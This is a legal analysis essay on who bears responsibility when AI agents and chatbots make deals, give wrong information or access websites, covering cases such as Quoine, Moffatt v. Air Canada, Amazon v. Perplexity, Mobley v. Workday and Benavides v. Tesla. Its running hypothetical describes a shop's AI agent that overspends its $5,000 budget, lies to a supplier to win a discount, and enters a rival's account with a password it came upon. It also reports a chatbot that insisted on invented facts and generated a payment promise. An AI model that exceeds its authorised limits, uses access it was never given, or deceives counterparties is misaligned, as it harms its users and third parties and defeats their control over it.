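That law normally depends on what the other side knew. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, on which the drafters relied, lets a party who alone was mistaken escape the contract in some circumstances, for example where the other party had reason to know of the mistake and the mistaken party did not bear the risk of it. This test is manageable when the other party is a human being, but when it is a program, someone has to explain what it means for a program to have reason to know something.

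### A sale at 250 times the market price

The Singapore Court of Appeal made the fullest judicial attempt at an explanation in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market-maker, placing orders to buy and sell so that customers had someone to trade with. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed its orders. The program lost access to outside prices, and the exchange ran short of orders. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed the cryptocurrency ether might be unable to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.

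That price came from another market-maker, B2C2. Its program inserted a price of 10 bitcoin for one ether whenever it found too few orders on the exchange to work from. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 sold about 309 ether in 13 trades for more than 3,092 bitcoin, when the ether was worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine noticed the next day and cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract.

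Quoine argued that its customers had bought by mistake. In Singapore a contract is void if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knows it. A court may also set a contract aside if the other party only ought to have known but behaved unconscionably. Neither party's staff had known about the trades until they were over, so the four judges in the majority looked to the person who wrote B2C2's program. Because the program was deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, its response to an empty market was something its programmer had chosen. The judges asked whether he knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken person would accept the resulting offer, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that mistake.

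The programmer was Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2. The majority accepted the trial judge's finding that Boonen chose the 10-bitcoin price mainly to protect the company against unexpected events. He also needed some figure to keep the program running, and had not thought in any detail about how anyone might accept it. The majority would also have taken into account anything he learned between writing the program and the trades. So someone who discovers a fault in the market and leaves a program running to profit from it cannot rely on having been innocent when writing the code.

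The majority also rejected the defence for a simpler reason. The customers had made no mistake about a term of the contracts, because both sides' programs had worked out the price exactly as designed. They had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, and a wrong assumption about the circumstances does not make a contract void, even if the other party knows about it.

Lord Mance, the sole dissenter according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020), would have adapted the rules to algorithms. According to the Asia Law Network, he thought the mistake was fundamental enough for a court to intervene, provided the party that profited had acted unconscionably and knew the relevant facts. His approach depends on what a reasonable person who learned the circumstances would have seen, so it can take account of how the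 price looked after the program had produced it.

### When no programmer chose the price

The law firm Kingsley Napley observed that the case might have been much harder if the computer had decided the price limits. An AI agent does roughly that, because no person writes down what it should offer in an empty market, and it may not make the same offer twice. If a court asked what the programmer knew about such an offer, it would almost always find that the programmer had never considered it.

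Applied literally, then, the majority's test would let a business keep whatever its AI agent gained from other people's errors, as long as its staff were not watching. The majority quoted two scholars who thought it could not be right for automated trading to give a business that kind of immunity, so the judges would presumably try to avoid that result. The majority's rule about later knowledge partly does so. If a deployer instructs an AI agent to hunt for pricing errors, or sees absurd profits in the records and lets the agent continue, a court can examine what the deployer knew.

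The hard case is an honest deployer who never checked, but whose AI agent recorded in its log that the seller had probably left out a zero. Under the majority's approach, the court has no human knowledge to consider. Mance's approach is easier to apply, since a judge can ask whether the price would have looked like an obvious error to a reasonable buyer. The majority objected that traders who choose to deal through algorithms have given up a last look at the terms, and that it would be artificial for a court to supply one. This is persuasive for two programs that trade in milliseconds, but much less so for an AI agent that exchanges e-mails with a sales manager over an afternoon, because either business could have stopped to read them.

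### Two chatbots, two results

Software can also cost a business money by giving out wrong information. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the reply linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied in time but received no refund, although an airline employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

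Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, since customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 plus interest and fees.

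The claim was in tort, for negligent misrepresentation, and Rivers did not have to decide whether the chatbot had made a contract. The damages still came to the difference between the full fare and the reduced one, which is roughly what the chatbot had offered. Rivers also did not need much evidence of carelessness. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the contradiction between the two parts of its website was enough to show carelessness. The airline might have done better by relying on its conditions of carriage, but it never produced them.

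The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached the opposite result in December 2025, according to the law firm King & Wood Mallesons in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026). A man named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions, and it described a campus that did not exist. When Liang objected, the chatbot repeated that the campus was real. It then generated a promise to pay 100,000 yuan, about $14,400, if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

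The court held that software has no civil status in Chinese law and so cannot make a binding promise of its own. It also held that the company had not made a promise through the chatbot. The chatbot was not the company's agent, representative or messenger, and there was no evidence that the company had set it up to convey an intention to pay compensation. Liang could not reasonably treat the chatbot's unpredictable output as the company's commitment. His complaint about the false information also failed, because the company had displayed clear warnings and used the industry's usual methods of improving accuracy. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, Liang had also failed to show any harm, since the false information did not affect his later decisions.

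Neither decision gave the chatbot legal standing, so the two companies fared differently for other reasons. The most important is the purpose of each chatbot. Air Canada used its chatbot to answer customers' questions about its own fares, and customers would expect those answers to be right. The Chinese company supplied a general tool that anyone could ask about anything, and university campuses were not its business. Moffatt also spent money because of the reply, whereas Liang lost nothing. If the Chinese company's chatbot had misquoted the company's subscription price, and a customer had paid for a year on that basis, the case would look much more like Moffatt's.

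Part of the Hangzhou reasoning would cause trouble if other courts extended it to AI agents that negotiate. A business that lets software bargain has not settled on a price in advance, so if the other side had to prove that a person intended each term, the business could keep the good deals and disown the bad ones. The Uniform Act's drafters avoided this by inferring intention from the use of the machine. The ruling need not go that far, because the Chinese company had not used its chatbot to make contracts.

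### Proposed rules for unexpected deals

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. Countries may choose to enact it, and it expressly covers systems that are not deterministic. Under Article 7, an automated system's action counts as that of the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure (UNCITRAL, 2025). An unexpected outcome is not enough on its own to defeat this rule. The accompanying guide for legislators suggests that courts look at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited, so they do not have to investigate anyone's state of mind.

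Under Article 8, however, the other party may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it. The guide's starting point is still that a business bears the risk of what its own system does.

Article 8 is closer to Mance's view in *Quoine* than to the majority's, because a court can apply it without identifying a programmer. In that case, the customers could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market rate, and B2C2 would have struggled to show that it had no reason to suspect that they hadn't. But the article is optional, and some participants in the drafting thought it unnecessary or even undesirable, since it might interfere with domestic rules on mistake. UNCITRAL also considered a general rule for inferring a party's state of mind from the design of its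 software, but left the matter to judges.

The European Law Institute, a non-profit body that recommends legal reforms, adopted model rules for consumers' digital assistants in April 2025 (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). According to *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), Article 6 covers how the consumer can control a purchase, through a confirmation step, a chance to object or an opt-out, and Article 22 limits when an assistant's actions count as the consumer's. The rules are only recommendations, and they would not help a shopkeeper buying stock.

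US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in 2026. The Regulatory Review reports that the bill would require consumer-facing AI agents to work under documented, limited and revocable authorisation from their users and to record what they do. These requirements would make it easier to prove what a user had allowed, but a court would still have to decide whether the user must pay for a purchase that exceeded that authorisation.

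### The $20,000 order

Suppose the seller is a wholesaler in a state that has adopted the Uniform Act, and the AI agent placed the order through the shop's usual account. The shop cannot argue that no person approved the order, since § 14 rules that out. Its better argument is that the order was not its act because it had set a $5,000 limit, but the wholesaler did not know about the limit. Thomson Geer's *Agency reimagined* (2026) states that, for human agents in Australian law, internal limits on authority are irrelevant unless someone has communicated them to the other side. A US court would probably reach the same result through apparent authority, or by treating the software as the shop's tool. The order would also be the shop's under the UNCITRAL rules.

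The shop would then have to argue mistake. The shopkeeper did not mistype anything, so § 10's protection for individuals does not apply. By the reasoning in *Quoine*, the shopkeeper was not mistaken about the terms either, and had only assumed the AI agent would stay within its budget, much as Quoine's customers assumed the exchange would work.

The shop's best chance is to show that the wholesaler had reason to know something was wrong. An order at normal prices from a shop that sometimes buys in bulk would not be suspicious, but an order for 20 times the shop's usual quantity might be. If the shop's AI agent mentioned the $5,000 limit while haggling, the wholesaler could also hardly claim to have been unaware of it. If the wholesaler was also using an AI agent and no employee read the messages, the court would face the question that *Quoine* left open.

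Even if the shop loses, it may not owe the full $20,000. If it cancels before delivery and the wholesaler can sell the goods to someone else, the wholesaler can claim mainly what it lost on the resale. The shopkeeper should therefore cancel as soon as they discover the order, which also avoids appearing to ratify it.

The supplier who gave a discount because of the AI agent's lie is in a different position, since it wants to get out of its contract. Under general US contract law, a party can usually undo a deal it made because of an important false statement, even if the person responsible for the statement did not know it was false. So if the AI agent's words count as the shop's, the supplier does not have to prove that the shopkeeper lied. But undoing the deal is little use once the shop has sold the goods and spent the proceeds. To get damages, the supplier will probably need a claim like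 Moffatt's, which would require showing that the shop took too little care over what its AI agent told people.

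## When an AI agent acts, has its user acted or the company that supplies it?

In most contract disputes it is clear whose software made the deal, because the business that runs the software is also the one buying or selling. It is less clear who logged in to the rival's account, because the AI agent may have been running on its supplier's servers when it entered the password. A court that treats the AI agent as a tool must still decide whose tool it was at that moment. US judges have faced this problem in two cases. So far the supplier has mostly won in the one about a shopping assistant and mostly lost in the one about hiring software.

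### A shopping assistant in Amazon's store

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can find and buy products on Amazon from inside a customer's account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to make the browser send a line of identifying text that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

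In an October 2025 letter, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising the Assistant and of claiming broad rights to collect customers' passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. It also said the Assistant made shopping worse, for example by not offering to add a product to a delivery already on its way. Amazon sued in November 2025, arguing that a trespass using "code rather than a lockpick" is no less unlawful (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025).

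Amazon sued mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the anti-hacking statute, which applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation, or exceeds their authorisation, and obtains information. A company that loses at least $5,000 in a year as a result can sue. Amazon also sued under a similar California statute.

In March 2026 the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that protects a claimant until trial. Customers had let the Assistant into their accounts, but Chesney considered Amazon's refusal to authorise it decisive. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's site and required it to destroy the data it had obtained there. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the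 western states, put the order on hold while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

### Who entered Amazon's computers?

The appeal judges did not seem to favour Perplexity when they heard argument in June. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity’s Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026) describes a sceptical panel that struggled with both sides' positions. Riley's *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that one judge also worried about the unintended consequences of upholding the order.

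On 4 August the panel set the injunction aside, holding that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. It therefore did not decide whether Amazon's refusal overrode its customers' permission. The judges said that accessing a computer means entering the system itself, so they looked at how the requests travelled. When a customer asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers. Those servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and the customer's browser carries them out. Amazon's servers exchange messages only with the customer's computer.

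The judges read "whoever" to mean a person, citing a federal definition that includes individuals and companies. The Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The law firm ZwillGen explains that software therefore cannot intentionally access a computer in the sense the statute requires.

This reading excludes the Assistant, but it does not settle whether the customer or Perplexity acted, since the definition the judges cited also counts a company as a person. The judges chose the customer because of the route the requests took. Perplexity would have had a weaker case if they had asked who decided on each click, because a customer might ask for a cheap kettle and Perplexity's servers would then work out which links to follow. The judges acknowledged that the Assistant depends on instructions from both the user and Perplexity's servers.

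The route also helped the judges deal with *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit decision most favourable to Amazon. Power Ventures let people manage several social networks in one place, and its systems sent messages on Facebook with users' agreement. The court held the company liable because Facebook had withdrawn permission. According to the August panel, that court had focused on authorisation and assumed that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook's computers. Power Ventures's own systems had also sent the messages directly rather than through a user's machine.

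The judges found a closer comparison in *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a trial court ruling from California. BrandTotal's browser extension collected data that Meta had already sent to the user's computer, and the trial judge held that this was not access to Meta's servers. The panel accepted that the Assistant does much more than copy a page, but Perplexity's servers, like BrandTotal's extension, did not communicate directly with the website.

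The comparison is reasonable if access means a connection between two computers. It is less convincing for the California statute, which defines access more broadly and, according to the panel, covers a person who causes the access. Perplexity's instructions were at least part of the cause each time the Assistant opened a page. The panel still held that the user was the relevant person under both statutes.

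The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applies even in a civil case like Amazon's because the same words also define a crime. The judges reasoned that if using the Assistant without Amazon's permission were hacking, ordinary customers might be committing crimes by shopping with an AI browser. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction would also "impair consumer choice" and hold back a new technology.

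The panel limited its ruling to the meaning of access on the facts before it. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", the panel wrote, and it left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort for the Assistant's actions. Because the decision concerned a preliminary injunction, the panel was predicting who would win at trial and did not settle the case.

### Objections from website owners

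Amazon asked for a rehearing two weeks later, arguing that the panel had not respected the trial judge's findings of fact and had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision. According to MLex (2026), its broader complaint was that website owners would lose control over the terms on which "potentially destructive AI agents" enter their systems, although owners are best placed to prevent the damage.

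The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body, supported Amazon. It said the ruling left "profound uncertainty" about when the operator of an AI agent is responsible for what the agent does, and that the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The words "operator" and "control" both imply that the supplier keeps running the product after a customer has it.

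The digital rights groups that filed briefs for Perplexity see the relationship differently. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) says that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool, and calls the ruling legally and technically correct. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad interpretation of the hacking laws. The groups' argument about access is strong, because a statute written against break-ins fits poorly when account holders have let the agent into their own accounts. They have a weaker answer to Amazon's complaint about disguise, because a website cannot easily keep out an AI agent, or limit what it does, if the agent looks like any other visitor.

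In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the lawyer Kieran McCarthy (2026) welcomes the outcome and writes that the panel replaced a bad precedent with a better one. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, was less sure in a comment on the same post. Goldman argues that website owners need some legal power to fend off hostile attacks but will also claim more of it than they should have.

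On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeal judges something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a good deal because the judges limited their holding to the record they had seen.

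### Hiring software as the employer's agent

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the supplier wants the court to treat its software's actions as those of its customers alone. Many employers use Workday's software to handle job applications. Mobley, whom some of those employers rejected, alleges that the software's recommendations are more likely to count against people who are Black, over 40 or disabled. Much of the case is about disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a protected group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it.

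Federal discrimination statutes regulate employers, and Workday argued that they did not apply to it because it was not going to employ Mobley. The trial judge, Rita Lin, dismissed Mobley's original complaint but let him try again, and in July 2024 she refused to dismiss the new version. A motion to dismiss, which Bussing calls a legal "So what?" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, tests only whether there would be a legal claim if everything in the complaint were true.

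Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing in the complaint showed that it recruited candidates. She accepted that it might be the employers' agent because, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains, employers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, had filed a brief supporting the idea that the supplier of such software could be directly liable.

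Workday argued that it sold a tool and employers did the hiring. Lin thought the software, as Mobley described it, took part in deciding who went forward rather than just applying criteria that employers had chosen. She also worried that an artificial line between software and human decision-makers could gut discrimination law. If an employer hired an outside firm to read applications, and the firm's staff threw out those from older people, an applicant could sue the firm as the employer's agent. If the law drew that line, the firm could escape liability by replacing its readers with a program.

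The ruling is consistent with the Restatement because the alleged agent is Workday, not its software. But the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would suggest a different defendant.

In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants to join a collective action, a kind of group lawsuit, over age discrimination, and more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday then argued that the federal age statute does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts had taken that view, according to HR Dive, but Lin allowed the claims. In July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling before the case ends. She had also let the claims under California law proceed in June, Law360 reports.

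The parties now disagree over how many people the case should cover. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and to reject proposed classes that could cover millions of applicants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". More than 11,500 organisations use its software, and each decides whether to switch on the disputed features and how to configure them. Two companies built those features and trained them on different data. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the collective. The hearing on the proposed classes is due in March 2027, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). No court has yet found that Workday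 discriminated against anyone or that it was the employers' agent.

### Why the two suppliers fared differently

Workday and Perplexity make much the same argument, that the customer was in charge and the company only supplied the software. The results differ partly because the statutes are worded differently. Liability under hacking law depends on who entered a computer, so a company whose servers never contacted that computer has a good defense. Discrimination law is concerned with who did an employer's work, which has little to do with how messages travel between servers.

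Deciding who acted also has different consequences in the two cases. When the Ninth Circuit decided that the customer had accessed Amazon's computers, Amazon's hacking claim against Perplexity failed. If Mobley proves that Workday was the employers' agent, the employers will still be responsible, because an employer is responsible for the hiring it delegates. A court that can hold both companies responsible does not have to decide which of them was behind each output, and can leave them to dispute what share each pays.

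Lenity points the same way, because Lin was interpreting civil anti-discrimination statutes and had no reason to worry about turning millions of shoppers into criminals. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the Ninth Circuit's description of the Assistant as a general rule that users, rather than suppliers, are responsible for what AI agents do.

### How a product's design can change who acted

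Many AI agents run outside the user's browser. A company can host the agent's browser on its own servers, so the user types a request and the website receives its traffic from the supplier. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* concludes that such products carry more risk under the hacking statutes, and Ropes & Gray advise developers that it is safer to keep the user's device as the point of contact.

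This distinction is a strange basis for responsibility. Two customers could give the same instruction, and their AI agents could visit the same pages and buy the same kettle, yet only one supplier would have accessed Amazon's computers. Few users would know which kind of product they had. The distinction makes some sense in hacking law, which exists to stop people from breaking into computers, but courts would have no good reason to apply it in contract or tort.

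When a design makes the agent's actions the user's rather than the supplier's, the user becomes answerable for them. The panel said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms for users. Amazon has since invoked those terms against Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Constantin reports that shoppers who sent Muse to the store in September saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent violated Amazon's conditions of use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods.

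Customers who use an AI agent in their own Amazon accounts probably face little risk under hacking law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they take information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse information they are allowed to see. A breach of Amazon's terms would be a contract matter, and Amazon would more likely close an account than sue. Businesses face greater risk. The analytics firm hiQ won a Ninth Circuit ruling that collecting public data from LinkedIn was not hacking, but LinkedIn then pursued it for breaking the site's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban, according to Ropes & Gray.

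Courts may also treat the supplier as the actor. Cooley reads the August opinion as suggesting that a company with more control over its AI agent might itself have accessed the website. Goldman expects courts to examine what each supplier does to help its users, and to treat the supplier as the actor once it crosses "some undefined and currently invisible line". He compares Perplexity with RMG, which supplied ticket brokers with software to buy up scarce concert tickets. RMG also helped to run the software, for instance by routing purchase requests through different internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them, and Ticketmaster won against RMG itself. Goldman warns that an unclear line will produce inconsistent rulings and expensive litigation.

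In deciding whether the supplier acted, a court should give more weight to choices that the supplier made for its own reasons or against the wishes of others, such as disguising the AI agent, evading a block, or secretly favouring sellers that pay commission. Every supplier helps to choose its agent's steps, because that is what customers pay for, so treating all such help as control would make suppliers the actors in nearly every case. Perplexity's refusal to identify the Assistant would weigh against it on this test, though it might not be enough to show that Perplexity entered anybody's computer. The test would also weigh against Workday if its own model, rather than the employers' settings, produced the pattern of rejections that Mobley alleges.

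The August ruling is only of limited help to the rival whose account the shop's AI agent entered. If the agent worked through a browser on the shop's computer, the court's reasoning suggests that the shopkeeper accessed the account. But Perplexity's customers had told the Assistant to shop on Amazon, while the shopkeeper had said nothing about the rival's site. If the agent ran on its supplier's servers, the supplier seems more likely to be the one who accessed the account, but nobody there had heard of the rival. The statute also requires intentional access, so a court might find that neither of them broke it. The rival would then need a claim that does not require anyone to have meant to log in, such as one for negligence or for a defective product.

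## Is an AI agent a product, and when is it defective?

Product liability fits the instrument view more easily than any other part of tort law, because it already covers harm caused by things that have no intentions. The claimant must show that a company made or sold a product and that a defect in it caused the harm. The shopkeeper's rival would not have to show who entered its account or what anyone meant to do. Because much of product liability is strict, the rival might win even against a careful developer.

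Gabison and Xian note that many scholars favour this approach for AI because the systems are opaque and users have difficulty finding or fixing defects. Developers object that they cannot predict what customers will do with an AI agent, so they cannot estimate their risk. The approach also faces legal obstacles because courts developed these rules mainly for physical goods.

### Three kinds of defect

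The closest US case to reach a verdict is *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* (2026), the car was doing about 62 mph when it passed a stop sign and a flashing red light and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Autopilot did far less on its own than an AI agent does, but AI agents will raise the same question of who should pay when a person stops watching a machine that still needs watching.

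In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) decided which claims the jury should hear. Florida, like most states, recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, as when one car leaves the factory with a loose brake pipe. A design defect affects the whole product line. A product can also be defective solely because its warnings are inadequate.

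The manufacturing claim failed because, as WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla* explains, the plaintiffs had no evidence that the car departed from Tesla's intended design. Most claims about AI agents would face the same difficulty, since every customer uses a copy of the same model. A claimant could argue that a developer's published rules against lying describe its intended design, so a model that lies departs from that design. The claimant would then not have to propose a better design. But if every copy has the same tendency to lie, a court that follows the usual distinction between manufacturing and design defects will probably treat the tendency as a design defect.

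Bloom let the warning claim go to the jury. The car's display had told McGee to pay attention and be ready to take over, but it had not mentioned injury or death, and Florida courts treat such a message as an instruction rather than a warning. The owner's manual did mention them. McGee had not read it, which normally defeats a warning claim, but the plaintiffs argued that the manual was electronic and hard to access. A developer that puts its only serious warnings deep in its terms of service could face the same argument.

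### Two tests of a bad design

Florida has two tests for a design defect, and a claimant can use either. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in a way the maker could foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

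Tesla's advertising mattered under the first test. McGee testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would keep him in his lane and avoid crashes. Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, pointed to a 2016 Tesla commercial stating that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Tesla objected that Cummings could not say how the emergency braking should have been designed. Bloom replied that an expert can testify that a product fell short of what consumers expect without saying how to redesign it.

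That would help someone suing over an AI agent, who would struggle to explain what went wrong inside the model. But expectations are an unreliable standard for a new technology. People may not have a clear idea of how safely software should handle a shop's purchasing, and if AI agents often misbehave, people may come to expect it. The developer's own marketing is probably the best evidence. If a company advertises an AI agent that can run a shop overnight, customers can reasonably expect the shop to be in good order the next morning.

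For the risk-utility test, the plaintiffs argued that Tesla could have blocked Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, used a camera to check that drivers were watching the road, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. The evidence was strongest for the road restriction. General Motors already restricted its system in this way, federal accident investigators had recommended something similar, and Tesla's expert admitted that the company could have done it.

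*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) replies that none of the three features was standard in 2019, and that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may also brake for imaginary ones and cause a crash behind it. Florida law does judge a design by the technology available when the maker built the product. But Bloom held that complying with industry standards is evidence that a product is sound but does not settle the matter. AI developers could hardly rely on such compliance anyway, because the industry has few settled standards for AI agents.

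### How a jury reached $243 million

The case went to trial on strict liability alone. In August 2025 the jury put McGee's share of the fault at 67% and Tesla's at 33%, and valued the victims' losses at about $129 million. Under Florida law each party generally pays only for its own share, so Tesla owed about $42.6 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) breaks this down into $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, bringing its total to $242.6 million.

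Bloom upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that punitive damages are hard to reconcile with strict liability, because Florida allows them only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, while strict liability requires no fault. The foundation also notes that Tesla followed industry standards and kept improving its safeguards. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages against Tesla on facts the foundation considers materially similar.

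The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the judgment or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation Tesla owes. That would reduce them to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. The foundation's one-to-one limit would reduce the total to about $85 million. The ratio depends heavily on which losses are counted, since the $200 million in punitive damages is 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensation but only about 1.6 times the victims' full losses. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) page still lists the appeal as pending, with the latest entry from 9 July.

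### What is an alternative design for a trained model?

An AI agent's behavior comes partly from ordinary software, which engineers can change much as a carmaker can add a camera or change a braking rule, and partly from a trained model, which they cannot edit line by line. Claimants will therefore find it much easier to propose changes to the software around the model.

One such change is a confirmation step. Suppose an AI agent exceeds its user's budget once in 10,000 orders, with an average loss of $15,000, or $1.50 per order. If each confirmation takes ten seconds and the user's time is worth $20 an hour, the step costs less than six cents per order. Users may come to approve requests without reading them, but even if they caught only one bad order in ten, the step would save 15 cents per order. An agent that asked only about orders above the budget would take less of the user's time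 and probably get more of the user's attention.

The developer could have helped the rival by limiting the AI agent to passwords the shopkeeper had given it, so that it could not use one it found by chance. This resembles restricting the roads on which Autopilot can be used, and a claimant could explain it to a jury without mentioning the model.

Neither change would have prevented the lie to the supplier, so the supplier would have to argue that different training would have produced a more honest agent. The supplier could test this by giving the shop's AI agent and a competitor's the same bargaining task 1,000 times each. If the shop's agent lied 40 times and the competitor's twice, the competitor's design would have avoided 95% of the lies, so it would probably have avoided this one. If the competitor's agent lied 25 times, its design would still be safer but would have avoided less than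 40% of the lies, and the supplier would struggle to prove that the defect had probably caused its loss. The developer could also reply that the more honest model is worse at its job or refuses too many reasonable requests.

The parties would argue over whether such a test was realistic. In *Benavides*, Tesla's expert ran three rounds of crash tests. Bloom excluded the first, in which cars approached a target from behind at 25 mph in daylight, and admitted the other two, which were run at night at about the speed of the real crash. A realistic test of an AI agent would need the same version of the model, the same instructions and similar replies from whoever the agent was dealing with. The claimant may be unable to arrange one if the developer has withdrawn the model.

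### Product, service or speech?

Claimants must persuade a court that an AI system is a product before they can argue that it is defective. The first prominent ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide after long conversations with chatbot characters on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The company argued that its app was a service rather than a product and, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* recounts, that strict liability did not apply because software is not a tangible good. It also argued that the First Amendment barred the suit, as it had barred earlier ones over music, films and video games.

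On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead, holding that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) explains how she distinguished the app from its content. Courts generally do not treat ideas and expressions as products, and a Connecticut court had refused to do so in a case alleging that the story of the video game *Mortal Kombat* had inspired a stabbing. But a Florida court had treated the Lyft ride-hailing app as a product because the claim concerned a fault in the app rather than any ideas in it. Conway was also not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

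Conway also let Garcia's claim against Google go ahead on the theory that Google had made a component. The maker of a part can be liable if the part is itself defective, or if the maker took a substantial role in building it into a product and the combination is defective. Garcia alleged that Google had supplied the app with AI technology and the computing power to run it. By the same reasoning, the company that trained the model inside the shop's AI agent could be liable alongside the firm that sold the agent.

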